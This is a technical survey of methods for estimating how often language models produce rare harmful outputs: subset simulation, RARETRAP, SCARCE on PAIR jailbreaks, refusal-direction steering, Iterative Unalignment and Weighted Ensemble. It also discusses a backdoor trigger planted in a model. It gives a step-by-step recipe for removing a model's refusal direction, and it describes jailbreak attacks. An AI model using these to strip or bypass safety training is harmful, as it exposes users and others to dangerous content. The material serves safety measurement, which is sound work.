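Assuming independence can produce very inaccurate estimates. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) gives the example of counting valid Sudoku grids. Treating the 27 rules for rows, columns and boxes as independent gives an estimate of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ grids, whereas the true number is about 7 × 10²¹. The same problem can arise with neural networks. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second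 computes it again and checks that the two answers agree, which they always do. A method that models each layer separately and treats the answers as independent coin flips would estimate the probability of agreement as one half.

The Center acknowledges that accurate estimation is also computationally intractable in general. It hopes to estimate well enough to catch a model that deliberately chooses to cause harm. Treating a network as random is reasonable only if nothing has selected it for the behaviour in question, but training selects networks for their behaviour. Hilton accepts that an estimator may need a hint about where a planted trigger lies.

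Token search won on the benchmark, which seemed to count against the hash argument. Hilton conceded in October 2025 that search methods were in the lead, and the Center noted that more advanced samplers, which it had not tried, might have widened the gap. Parulekar and Liu's results weaken this objection, because QLD overtakes token search when zero estimates are left uncorrected. But they don't confirm the hash argument, because a large enough random search would have found triggers for every target on the benchmark. Each target had at least five among 4.3 billion ordinary prompts.

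QLD and GA-AMLS might do no better than search on the 2032 example. Both estimate only what last-layer activations look like, using 65,536 ordinary prompts. If the part of the model that detects 2032 stays inactive on all of those prompts, their data contain no sign of it. Finding it would require a method that analyses the computation in earlier layers, and nobody has shown that such a method can beat sampling on a trained transformer. The Center has turned to simpler networks with random weights.

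## Subset simulation over prompts through embeddings

Prompts lack the natural score and small random moves that suit subset simulation, but embedding vectors can supply both. Two systems from 2026 use embeddings this way. SCARCE turns text into vectors and measures how close each one is to known failures. RARETRAP draws random vectors and turns them into prompts, so it always has a real prompt to run, unlike GA-AMLS, which moved through the target model's activations.

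### A score learned from labelled failures

Wang and colleagues set out SCARCE in three steps:

1. Collect inputs labelled as failures or as normal, and use an encoder f to turn each into a vector.
2. Choose a "ruler" G, a function of the vector that is larger closer to the failures.
3. Run subset simulation with G(f(x)) as the score, keeping the best 10% of samples at each level.

The simplest ruler measures how far a new vector lies along the line from the average normal vector to the average failure. Another, called PC1, measures along the direction in which the vectors vary most. The Mahalanobis ruler measures the distance to the average failure, giving more weight to directions in which failures vary little.

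All of them require failures to occupy a distinct region of the embedding space. Jailbreaks may weaken that separation. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) compared responses in the space of MPNet, a general-purpose text encoder, and found that safe and unsafe responses were closer together under jailbreak prompts. SCARCE instead takes its embeddings from the judge, which should separate safe and unsafe responses better because it was trained to tell them apart. A kind of failure missing from the labelled examples may still get a low score.

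Wang and colleagues first tested SCARCE on a classifier of handwritten digits. Across 100 images, a random perturbation changed the label 0.40% of the time on average. SCARCE's five best rulers all came within about 0.3% of that average, whereas ordinary subset simulation with a hand-made score gave 0.96%. But SCARCE used about 660,000 to 715,000 queries per image, compared with a million for the plain sampling that supplied the reference values, so an event this common doesn't need a rare-event method.

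### A guarantee against overestimates

SCARCE chooses its levels from the same samples it uses for the estimate, and a user may stop it early. Wang and colleagues prove a bound meant to hold in spite of both. Let P̂ₗ be the running estimate after l levels, and Pₗ the product of the true conditional probabilities of the levels that the run has chosen. Their ratio Mₗ = P̂ₗ/Pₗ starts at 1. Suppose that at each level the expected estimate of the conditional probability, given everything so far, is no larger than the true value. Then Mₗ is a supermartingale, a process whose expected next value never exceeds its current one, and a theorem called Ville's inequality gives

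Pr[P̂ₗ ≥ Pₗ/δ at any level l] ≤ δ.

With δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the estimate stays below 20 times the true probability throughout the run.

The inequality gives a lower bound on the true probability, one-twentieth of the estimate, which is less useful for safety than an upper bound. It would still hold if the true probability were a thousand times the estimate. An estimate of zero always satisfies it, as do the estimates on Breitung's example that were a hundred times too low. Wang and colleagues' appendix calls the reported probability a valid upper bound, but that does not follow from the inequality.

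The assumption is also hard to meet exactly. The estimate is fixed at 10% at every intermediate level, so the assumption requires the true share above the threshold to be at least 10%. But a threshold taken from a finite sample is too high about half the time. This hardly matters with independent samples. If 2,000 of 20,000 survive, the expected value of Mₗ grows by only 0.05% per level. Samples from Markov chains have no such general limit, and Wang and colleagues rely on their experiments to argue that the assumption holds.

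### SCARCE's jailbreak probability

In the language-model experiment, a fraction η of a hypothetical "fleet" of users are attackers. The attacks come from PAIR, a method in which one model repeatedly rewrites a prompt to get past another's safety training. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Llama-Guard-3-8B judged the responses. A response counted as a jailbreak if the judge gave it more than an 80% probability of being unsafe. The data contained 2,016 requested behaviours, about half of them harmful, with 20 turns each.

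Attacks succeeded on 5% to 25% of turns. Wang and colleagues multiplied this success rate, π, by η to get the reference probability. With η = 10⁻³, this probability is between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. They assumed the other users contribute almost nothing to it.

SCARCE doesn't estimate the probability of a jailbreak directly. It estimates the probability of A, the event that the ruler's score exceeds a threshold, and then applies a correction:

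P(jailbreak) = P(A) × P(jailbreak | A)/P(A | jailbreak).

The two conditional probabilities come from labelled data. By Bayes' rule, their ratio equals P(jailbreak)/P(A) in those data, so the correction already contains the attack success rate. If h is the share of attack responses above the threshold and b the share of benign ones, the correction is π/h and the final estimate approaches

[ηh + (1 − η)b] × π/h = ηπ + (1 − η)πb/h.

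When b is zero, this equals the reference probability, ηπ. The experiment therefore tests whether subset simulation can recover a known mixture of attack and benign responses, not whether SCARCE can discover an unknown jailbreak rate. An analyst who knows η and can sample attackers separately only needs to measure π and multiply it by η, which is how Wang and colleagues obtained their reference.

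On that test, the PC1 ruler had an average error of 2.6% over five attack turns and values of η from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹. The reference values were much less certain, with bootstrap intervals extending about 28% on either side on average. Increasing the population beyond about 50,000 samples helped little.

Other rulers did far worse. The Mahalanobis ruler was off by 57% on average, and logistic regression by 115%. A rotated version of the centroid ruler, which was the most accurate on the digits, gave estimates about 40 times too high on average. Wang and colleagues propose choosing a ruler without reference values, using the KL divergence between the scores of normal and failed examples. Their method ranked six families of rulers in roughly the right order, but the bootstrap interval for the correlation with the correct order ran from 0 to 1.

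The last term in the formula shows why rarer events are harder to estimate. At η = 10⁻³, the estimate doubles if benign responses cross the threshold one-thousandth as often as attack responses do. At η = 10⁻⁶, it doubles if they cross one-millionth as often. Measuring such a low rate is itself a rare-event problem, and so is measuring how often benign users receive harmful answers.

The correction also must be refitted for each kind of attack. On attacks in the style of Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the correction fitted to PAIR attacks gave 58% of the constructed reference value at η = 10⁻³. Refitting it on labelled examples of the new attacks raised this to 103%, but those labels again supply the success rate.

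### Turning a random vector into a prompt

RARETRAP starts from a distribution that it can sample exactly. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use the token embeddings of a second model, the surrogate, to turn 200 random numbers into a prompt of 40 tokens:

1. Draw a vector z of 200 independent standard normal numbers.
2. For each position j in the prompt, compute eⱼ = μ + C^(1/2) Q Rⱼ z, where μ and C are the mean and covariance of the surrogate's token embeddings.
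3. Replace each eⱼ with the nearest real token in the surrogate's embedding space.
4. Turn the tokens into text and send it to the target model.

The matrix Q places the 200 numbers in the much larger embedding space, and Rⱼ rotates them differently for each position. Without the rotations, all 40 tokens would be the same. Eshra and colleagues draw these matrices at random once and keep them fixed, so the map from z to a prompt is deterministic.

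The score measures how severe the response is. One event is a response of at least 20,000 tokens. The other is extreme repetition, measured by how few of the response's two-, three- and four-token sequences are distinct. Both waste computing resources and have a natural scale, unlike a yes-or-no verdict on harm.

Subset simulation then runs on z with Au and Beck's component-wise moves. It keeps the best 100 of 1,000 vectors at each level, so each new level takes 900 more queries. The method requires only the target's responses. If at least 20 of the first 200 prompts trigger the event, it stops and reports the plain-sampling estimate, as it did in 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models.

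For responses of 20,000 tokens, with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the estimates for ten open-weight models ranged from 0.0013 for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 1 for Phi-4-reasoning. The estimates were 0.013 for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting and 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort. The lowest estimate was 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, for Claude at medium effort and a threshold of 6,000 tokens.

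### How well the search works

Nearby vectors often give the same prompt, because a small move may leave every nearest token unchanged. A slightly larger move changes a few tokens, which may change the response completely. Response length still appears to be a useful score, because a response that has already run long often never stops. For Qwen3-14B with its own embeddings as the surrogate, 1% of responses passed the second level, at 645 tokens, and about a third of the samples at that level reached 20,000 tokens.

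Identical prompts and equal response lengths cause ties, which the implementation doesn't correct for. If two successive levels have the same threshold, every sample has already passed the second level, but the method still multiplies the estimate by 0.1. This happened with Qwen3-14B when Eshra and colleagues reduced z from 200 numbers to 100. The tests with the model's own embeddings gave no estimate for either event after 5,500 queries.

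They checked RARETRAP against plain sampling in four configurations, with five runs each. The average estimate fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling in each configuration. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities covered by those comparisons. Checking the lowest Claude estimate to within 10% by plain sampling would take about 430,000 queries, whereas the RARETRAP run used 3,700.

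Most of the estimated probabilities are high enough to measure with plain sampling. At the 0.0033 estimated for Qwen3-14B, 2,800 plain samples would yield about nine hits and a relative error of 33%. The usual subset simulation formula gives a relative error of about 20% for the same number of queries if γ = 2 after the first level. Subset simulation has a clearer advantage at the lowest Claude estimate, where 3,700 plain samples would yield less than one hit on average.

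Another comparison suggests that single estimates can vary more than this formula implies. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, Qwen3-14B's estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens was 0.0039, and of reaching 32,768 tokens, 0.0076. Any output that reaches 32,768 tokens has also reached 20,000, so under the same prompt distribution the second probability can't be higher. Either random error was large or the two runs used different random matrices.

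### Random responses

The open-weight models ran at temperature 0, so z determined the response. The two commercial models used their providers' default random sampling, so their estimates average over both prompts and responses. Subset simulation still works if each chain state includes the recorded response as well as the prompt. A proposed move then draws a new prompt and response together, and a rejected move keeps the old pair. But a seed may have reached its level through an unusually long response to an ordinary prompt, and similar prompts are then unlikely to do the same.

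SCARCE's data contain one recorded response for each turn of an attack. The labels already include any randomness in the attacker or the target model, so the estimate can't show whether a successful prompt would work every time or only once in a hundred attempts.

### Whose prompts the probability refers to

The same model can have very different failure probabilities under different prompt distributions. RARETRAP shows this most directly when the surrogate changes. These are its estimates for responses of at least 20,000 tokens:

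| Target model | Prompts from the target's own embeddings | Prompts from Qwen3-0.6B's embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.995 | 0.385 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.545 | 0.0093 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.305 | 0.018 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.019 | 0.090 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.0039 | 0.016 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 |

Nemotron's probability falls by a factor of nearly 60, while Mistral's rises almost fivefold. Even with the same surrogate, the results depend on how vectors are converted to tokens. When Eshra and colleagues replaced their map with a random projection that ignored the embeddings' mean and covariance, Nemotron's median response fell from the 20,003-token limit to 592 tokens.

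They present the results as controlled comparisons, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in public use. A shared surrogate gives every model the same test, but the size of a difference between models still depends on the surrogate. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning's repetition probability was about 1.2 times that of Qwen3.8-27B with one surrogate and seven times with another.

The prompts are short strings of characters from several writing systems, with no clear request. Claude's provider blocked 73% of them with a safety filter, so the estimate for Claude describes the model and filter together. At higher levels, the search favoured prompts that passed the filter, and the blocked share fell to about 30%.

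The map can't produce every prompt. All 40 tokens depend on the same 200 numbers, so many combinations may be impossible, including ordinary English requests. The projection also pulls the vectors towards the centre of the embedding space, which favours tokens near there. With 4,096 embedding dimensions, the vectors' average squared distance from the mean is only about 5% of the real tokens' average. A model that misbehaves only after reading convincing news from 2032, as in Hilton's example, would probably get an estimate of zero.

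SCARCE's chains move among embeddings of responses, but the paper describes no decoder that turns a new vector back into text. Without one, an analyst can't run a new point on the target model or submit it to the judge. The prompts behind its data are more realistic than RARETRAP's, but they come from one attack method and from variants of about 200 original behaviours. Wang and colleagues consider this too narrow to model real users, so the analyst must assume a value for η, and doubling that value doubles the reference probability.

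An estimate for one prompt distribution can bound the probability for another only if the two overlap enough. If no prompt is more than K times as likely in public use as in the test, the event's probability in public use is at most K times its probability in the test. For RARETRAP's strings and ordinary English requests, K is enormous or infinite, so even a very accurate estimate gives no useful bound.

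## Rare responses to a fixed prompt: sampling from an altered model

When the prompt is fixed, only the response is random. A good proposal produces harmful responses often, while keeping the ones that are common under the target model common. A second language model is convenient for this because it samples one token at a time, without a Markov chain, and gives the exact probability of each token. Running the target model once over the finished response gives its probabilities for the same tokens. The importance weight is the product, over all tokens, of the target's probability divided by the proposal's, so there is no unknown constant like the Z in MHIS. On GPT-2 Small, Yang and colleagues found that a weighted sample took about 10% more computation than a plain one.

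A language model also adjusts its next-token probabilities to the prefix, which a table of separate token probabilities can't do. A small change inside the model shifts these probabilities after every possible prefix.

### Steering a model away from refusal

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, build the proposal by activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights alone. For harmful requests, they weaken the model's tendency to refuse:

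1. Run the target model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and record the activations just before the response begins.
2. Subtract the average harmless activation from the average harmful one and scale the result to length 1. This gives a candidate for the refusal direction r. Choose among the candidates from different layers and positions with a further 32 requests of each kind.
3. During generation, replace every activation h with h − λ(r·h)r.

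At λ = 0 the model is unchanged, and at λ = 1 the component along r is removed. A larger λ makes harmful responses more frequent but also moves the proposal further from the target.

Two more settings limit how much the weights vary. One mixes a share α of the target model's token probabilities into the steered model's, so no single token's ratio can exceed 1/α. The other switches back to the target model after the first t tokens, so the weight stops changing. Switching early suits refusals because the opening words often determine whether the model refuses. In one pair of responses that Angell and colleagues print, the refusal begins "I can't provide" and the harmful answer begins "I can provide".

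They choose λ, α and t using the cross-entropy method's criterion. They draw responses under randomly chosen settings, then pick from a grid the setting that gives the harmful responses the highest weighted log-likelihood. This takes few samples because there are only three numbers to choose. They choose a single setting on 10% of the requests and use it for all of them.

The main test used the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, without any jailbreak. A fine-tuned judge scored the responses of five models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Olmo-3-7B and Phi-4. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

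Angell and colleagues then compared 1,000 steered samples per request with the 10,000 plain ones. Most estimates agreed, and steering needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. This saving doesn't account for the work of building and choosing the steered model, although that work is spread over many requests.

They also estimated how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B flatter the user or invent facts, using 20 innocuous but leading prompts for each trait. Steering was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

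### What the steering results establish

The reference values are too coarse to confirm the claim about 10⁻⁴. At that probability, 10,000 plain samples contain one hit on average and none 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no hits from the comparison, so for requests with a true probability of 10⁻⁴, the remaining reference values average 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. At 10⁻³ there are about ten hits, and a 95% interval runs from about half the reference value to nearly twice it. The good evidence therefore extends only to about 10⁻³, where plain sampling is still practical.

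Some published estimates are far lower. When Phi-4 is asked for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate is 5.0 × 10⁻¹², but it rises to 1.5 × 10⁻³ when the request is lightly reworded. Another model, Grok-3, wrote 25 such rewordings for each of 309 requests, and they often changed the estimate by several powers of ten.

Plain sampling supports the high estimates. In a test of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer within 100 plain samples for 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the rewordings with the highest estimates. There is no comparable check on the low estimates. An average of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² means that every harmful response in the sample had a tiny weight, so the target model almost never writes any of them. The true probability is higher if the target model is more likely to give other harmful answers, which the steered model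 may have failed to produce.

An outside test in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) was much less favourable. The paper compared steering with its own method, a form of splitting, on Llama-3.1-8B. Each method had five runs, with a total of 1,024 samples per run. On requests for disinformation, 2.3% of the steered model's responses were harmful, compared with 2.6% for the unaltered model. On requests for hate speech, the rates were 1.9% and 3.8%. Steering's average estimates were 31% and 44% too low, whereas the average of five plain runs of the same size would typically be within 10%. Sampling from a proposal that gives harmful responses less often than its target can't help, so this result probably reflects poor tuning more than a limit of steering, though it does show that the tuning can fail.

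The other comparison involved a rarer event. The target was a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and its probability of giving a toxic continuation to one prompt was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The steered model used as the proposal produced a toxic continuation in 45% of its samples. Across 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, its estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, whereas the formula for plain sampling gives 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. Steering gave an estimate of zero in 11% of runs, against an expected 84% for plain sampling. But the weights were so uneven that steering did not reduce the standard deviation, as in the twenty-token example with the bad-token probability raised to 0.9.

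Liu and colleagues also reused samples after widening the event. For another story prompt, they built the steered proposal for toxicity scores of 5 or more, and its average estimate was within about 3% of the reference. When they lowered the threshold to 3 and reweighted the same samples, the estimate was 58% too low, because the steered model rarely wrote the milder responses that now counted. A developer who revises the judge's instructions may therefore need a new proposal.

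Steering also needs examples, and the kind depends on the behaviour. Finding the refusal direction requires only harmful *requests*, which are easy to write. For flattery and invention, Angell and colleagues needed *responses* that show the trait, which they obtained by instructing the target model to behave that way. Choosing λ, α and t requires harmful responses in both cases. Yang and colleagues object that finding such responses can itself be a rare-event problem. The objection is strongest for behaviours that the model won't show even when instructed to, or that nobody has thought to ask for.

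### Iterative Unalignment

Yang and colleagues designed Iterative Unalignment to work without any examples of the event. It trains a copy of the target model until the event becomes common, then uses the copy as the proposal. The judge's yes-or-no verdict still defines the event, but a separate function, the surrogate, guides the training.

The simplest of their events is that a chosen token v appears anywhere in a response of L tokens. Hardly any response contains v, but the model gives v some probability at every position, whether or not it then draws it. The surrogate is the average logarithm of that probability,

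S(y) = (1/L) Σ ln q(v | prefix), summed over the L positions.

This function has a gradient with respect to the copy's weights, so it indicates how to make v likelier before v has ever appeared. The method works as follows:

1. Copy the target model and add small trainable matrices to its weights, a standard technique called LoRA.
2. Draw 128 responses from the current copy.
3. Compute the surrogate S and a penalty R on these responses. Take one gradient step that raises the average of S − λR, treating the text as fixed.
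4. Use the importance weights of the same responses to adjust λ, the strength of the penalty.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds, then freeze the copy.
6. Draw a fresh sample from the frozen copy and compute the importance-sampling estimate from that sample alone.

Without the penalty, the copy would learn to write v everywhere, in text that the target model would almost never produce. The penalty compares the two models' full next-token distributions at every position:

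R(y) = Σ Σ q(u | prefix) ln[q(u | prefix)/p(u | prefix)],

where p is the target model, the outer sum runs over positions and the inner one over all tokens u in the vocabulary. Averaged over the copy's own responses, R equals the KL divergence D(q ‖ p) between the two models' distributions over whole responses.

This is called the reverse KL divergence because the average is over the proposal's responses. The cross-entropy method minimises D(q* ‖ q), an average over responses in the event, but training starts with no such responses. The chi-squared divergence, which appears directly in the variance, is also hard to use, because a batch of 128 usually misses the responses that contribute most to it. A batch measures the reverse KL divergence well because it depends mostly on responses that the proposal writes. For the same reason, it does not show when the proposal has stopped producing a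 particular kind of response in the event.

Yang and colleagues tried other penalties. One used responses from the target model, but almost none of those responses are in the event, so it did not stop the copy from concentrating on a few ways of reaching the event. Another applied only to responses in the event, which left the copy unrestrained in the early rounds.

A fixed λ also worked badly. When it was too small, the copy concentrated on a few routes and the estimates came out far too low, and when it was too large, the event stayed rare. The adaptive rule multiplies λ after each round by exp(η(ρ − e)), where η is a step size, e is the effective sample size as a fraction of the number of responses, and ρ is a target for e. Until a tenth of the responses fall in the event, e covers the whole batch and ρ is 0.005. After that, e covers only the hits and ρ is 0.1. In a batch of 128, e can't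 be lower than 1/128, or 0.0078, which is above the first target, so the rule can only weaken the penalty in the early rounds. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule also can't detect missing routes.

### Accuracy and cost

The tests covered 319 events, using GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. In 246 of them, a single token has to appear. In another 63, the score from a simple profanity classifier, which adds up a fixed weight for each token, has to exceed a cutoff. The last ten require three particular tokens, in a set order for five events and in any order for the other five. Responses were 10, 30 or 50 tokens long on GPT-2 Small and 10 tokens long on Gemma-2.

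The table gives the number of samples needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the reference probability. The last column compares computing time, including training, and a value below 1 means that plain sampling took less time. All rows are for GPT-2 Small, and the first two are geometric means over ten events.

| Event | Probability | Samples after training | Plain samples | Saving in computing time |
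|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token in 50 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,103 | 9.24 × 10⁷ | 949 |
| One token in 10 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 349 | 8.73 × 10⁷ | 1,750 |
| Three tokens in order | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,152 | 2.4 million | 35 |
| Three tokens in any order | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 4,096 | 805,000 | 11 |
| Three tokens in any order | 8.06 × 10⁻⁵ | 640 | 37,000 | 0.56 |
| Three tokens in order | 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ | 256 | 29,000 | 0.42 |
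| Three tokens in order | 2.59 × 10⁻³ | 96 | 1,156 | 0.017 |

For the 50-token responses, Iterative Unalignment took about 37 minutes on one GPU, while plain sampling would take more than 24 days. Its advantage was smaller but still very large on Gemma-2. At 10 tokens and the same rarity, it needed 1,445 samples after training, compared with 1.35 × 10⁸ for plain sampling. Events with three tokens in any order were harder than events with a fixed order, because the proposal has to cover all six orders.

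The plain-sampling figures are close to 3/p, the number of draws that gives a 95% chance of at least one hit. Each event needs its own trained copy of the model, and on GPT-2 Small the training takes about as long as drawing 46,000 responses by plain sampling. For a single-token event with a probability above roughly 6 × 10⁻⁵, plain sampling therefore reaches factor-ten accuracy before the training finishes.

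The results for events with three tokens support this. Plain sampling took less computing time for two of the five ordered events and four of the five unordered ones. The rarest 10-token profanity events had probabilities of 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ on GPT-2 Small and 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ on Gemma-2. Estimating them took only 64 and 384 samples after training, but given the measured training times, plain sampling would have taken slightly less computing time for both. Training time doesn't depend on the accuracy required, so a stricter accuracy target moves the break-even point towards more common events.

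### The cross-entropy method on the same events

Yang and colleagues also ran the cross-entropy method on these events, with the surrogate as its score so that it could rank responses even when none was a hit.

The classical, importance-weighted form did worst. In each round it drew 128 responses, kept the best 15%, and adjusted the LoRA matrices to make those responses more likely, in proportion to their weights. After 300 rounds, an event with a probability of 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ had become only 1.6 times as common. Two rarer events each appeared once in 64,000 fresh samples. In other settings, this form concentrated on a narrow set of responses. Dropping the weights narrowed the set further, and the estimates were then far too low.

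A version that searched for a steering vector instead of changing the model's weights worked better. It added the vector either to the activations after every layer or to the logits. Each round drew 128 random vectors, generated one response with each, and moved the centre of the search halfway towards the average of the best 30% of vectors. For 10-token responses, this method needed substantially fewer samples than plain sampling at some levels of accuracy. When responses were 50 tokens long, it gave no measurable gain on single-token events and needed more samples than plain sampling on profanity.

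According to Yang and colleagues, the failures occur because the method learns by reinforcing responses it has already drawn. A good score can identify the best of 128 responses, but if all of them are far from the event, copying the best ones doesn't lead to a stable proposal. A gradient through the model's probabilities also carries information about tokens the model did not draw. Their experiments support this explanation, because the same kinds of steering vector gave better results when trained by gradient. Training the LoRA matrices by gradient was better still, so the flexibility of the proposal matters too.

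The comparison doesn't rule out the cross-entropy method for language models. A logit vector for GPT-2 Small has 50,257 entries, and 128 samples per round is far fewer than de Boer and colleagues advise for so many parameters. The version that worked best also omits the importance weights. Angell and colleagues had more success with the weighted criterion when they used it to choose only three settings.

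### Token events as a stand-in for harm

Yang and colleagues chose events whose reference probabilities they could compute accurately. For a single token, they add up its probability at every position until it first appears. The average of this sum over ordinary responses is exactly p, and even responses without the token contribute to it. About a million responses gave a relative error of 0.74% for an event with a probability of 4.0 × 10⁻⁹. Counting occurrences of the event would have taken more than 10¹² responses for the same accuracy. These reference probabilities are far better than those available for StrongREJECT.

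The same formula makes Iterative Unalignment unnecessary for these events. The reported error implies that about 5,600 ordinary responses would give a relative error of 10%, fewer than the 38,400 sampled during training. Those 5,600 responses would also give estimates for every other token in the vocabulary. The tested methods avoid this shortcut by design, because nothing like it is available when a judge has to read the whole response.

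Single-token events are also unusually easy to make common. Suppose a token had the same tiny probability at each of 50 positions, whatever the surrounding text. Raising that probability to 2% everywhere would give a relative variance of about 1.7 per sample, so 170 samples would be enough for a relative error of 10%. Many of the rarest targets on GPT-2 Small may come fairly close to this ideal, because they are odd strings, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "reportprint", that hardly fit any context. The real events are still harder, since the 50-token responses needed over a thousand samples for much looser accuracy. By contrast, a response that explains how to build a weapon, or an agent's decision to delete a database, depends on many tokens that make sense together, and no single token has to appear.

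Real harms may also lack a surrogate as good as the one for the token events, which directly raises the probability of what defines the event. For an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest a surrogate that favours delete commands in general. This surrogate would also favour attempts to delete data without the necessary permissions, which would waste samples but do little harm to the importance weights. A surrogate that is too narrow is more dangerous. If it favours one delete command and the agent usually uses another, the altered copy may almost never write the more likely command, and the estimate will usually be too low.

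Yang and colleagues tested such mismatches by training one copy of a small model to write the token "connect" and then using it for five different events. The error was smallest when the event was the appearance of that token alone, and it grew when other tokens could also satisfy the event or when the event required further tokens. A fixed rule judged the responses. They have not tested a surrogate for a harm that a judge has to recognise from its meaning. Angell and colleagues did use such a judge, but had no reliable reference values below about 10⁻³.

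## Rare responses to a fixed prompt: branching and resampling text

Splitting does not change the target model, so it needs no steering direction or training run. It also suits text unusually well, because the model can sample exact continuations of any copied prefix, without a Markov chain that might get stuck. The hard part is deciding which partial responses to copy.

### The prefix value in text

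The ideal guide is the prefix value, written here as ψ(s) for a prefix s. It obeys a simple recursion,

ψ(s) = Σ P(v | s) ψ(s + v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary,

where s + v is the prefix with v added. For a finished response, ψ is 1 inside the event and 0 outside it. For the empty prefix, it is p.

In the twenty-token example, only the number of bad tokens so far and the number of tokens left matter, so a short program can work backwards from the end and fill in every value. These are some of the values halfway through:

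| Bad tokens among the first ten | Share of ordinary responses | Prefix value | Share of the event's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 7% |
| 5 | 0.15% | 9.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 23% |
| 6 | 0.014% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 35% |
| 7 | 0.0009% | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 25% |
| 8 | 0.00004% | 1.3 × 10⁻² | 8% |

At this point, about 74% of ordinary responses have at most one bad token and can no longer reach the event. A sampler should stop extending them and instead generate many continuations of the few that have five, six or seven.

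This shortcut doesn't work for real text, because any two prefixes may have different distributions of continuations. The recursion then branches into the whole vocabulary at every step, and the calculation becomes infeasible within a few tokens. Estimating the values by sampling continuations is also impractical, because the sampler needs a value for every prefix it holds, and for a prefix with a value of 10⁻⁴ it takes about a million continuations to get a hundred hits.

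Practical methods therefore use a rough approximation of ψ. They can use it to choose which prefixes to copy and to change how the next token is drawn. If the approximation were exact, drawing the next token v with probability P(v | s)ψ(s + v)/ψ(s) would produce the ideal proposal q*.

### Weighted Ensemble

Liu and colleagues use the substitute only for copying. Their method, Weighted Ensemble, comes from a 1996 simulation of how proteins bind to each other, by Gary Huber and Sangtae Kim. It maintains N particles, which they call walkers. Each walker is a prefix with a probability weight:

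1. Start N walkers at the prompt, each with weight 1/N.
2. Let the target model extend every walker to the next checkpoint, a fixed number of tokens further on. The weights stay the same.
3. Sort the walkers into bins, so that prefixes with similar prospects of reaching the event share a bin.
4. Give each occupied bin about the same number of walkers. In a bin with total weight W and room for n walkers, draw n times with replacement from those present, in proportion to their weights, and give each copy the weight W/n.
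5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the responses are complete, then add up the weights of those in the event.

A bin that holds one promising prefix with a small weight may end up with hundreds of copies of it, each with a much smaller weight. A crowded bin loses walkers, and the weights of the remaining ones increase.

The estimate is unbiased for any number of walkers and any choice of bins. Let A be the sum of weight times prefix value over all walkers. Extending a prefix with the target model leaves its prefix value unchanged on average, by the recursion above. Resampling within a bin leaves the bin's contribution to A unchanged on average, because walkers are drawn in proportion to their weights. A starts at p and ends equal to the estimate, so the estimate averages p. This argument doesn't require knowing ψ. The bins may depend on the walkers, as long as they depend only on text written so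 far.

In the earlier example with bad and coded tokens, splitting on the bad-token count lost the coded route. Weighted Ensemble preserves that route by keeping at least one walker in every occupied bin, but only in the crowded bins, where the method is no better at finding it than plain sampling. A typical run would still estimate about half the true probability, while a very rare run would include a single heavily weighted coded response and produce a far higher estimate than the true value.

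### When reallocation beats plain sampling

Liu and colleagues derive the variance in the limit of many walkers. With K stretches of text between checkpoints, N times the variance tends to

σ² = U₀ + Σ Σ (π²/α)(U + V),

where the outer sum runs over the K − 1 intermediate checkpoints and the inner one over the bins. For each bin, π is the probability that an ordinary response falls in it, and α is the share of walkers it receives. U is the average variance that the next stretch of text adds to the prefix value, and V is the variance of the prefix value among prefixes in the same bin. U₀ is the variance added by the first stretch. Weighted Ensemble needs fewer samples than plain sampling exactly when σ² is below p(1 − p), and the gain is p(1 − p)/σ².

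The variance of plain sampling decomposes in the same way, but with π in place of π²/α and without V. Reallocation therefore multiplies each bin's contribution to the variance by π/α. If a bin receives 5% of the walkers, its contribution falls to a fiftieth if it contains 0.1% of ordinary responses, but grows tenfold if it contains half of them. The method therefore reduces variance when the prefixes that lead to the event are in bins that are rare under the target model, and increases it when they are in common bins.

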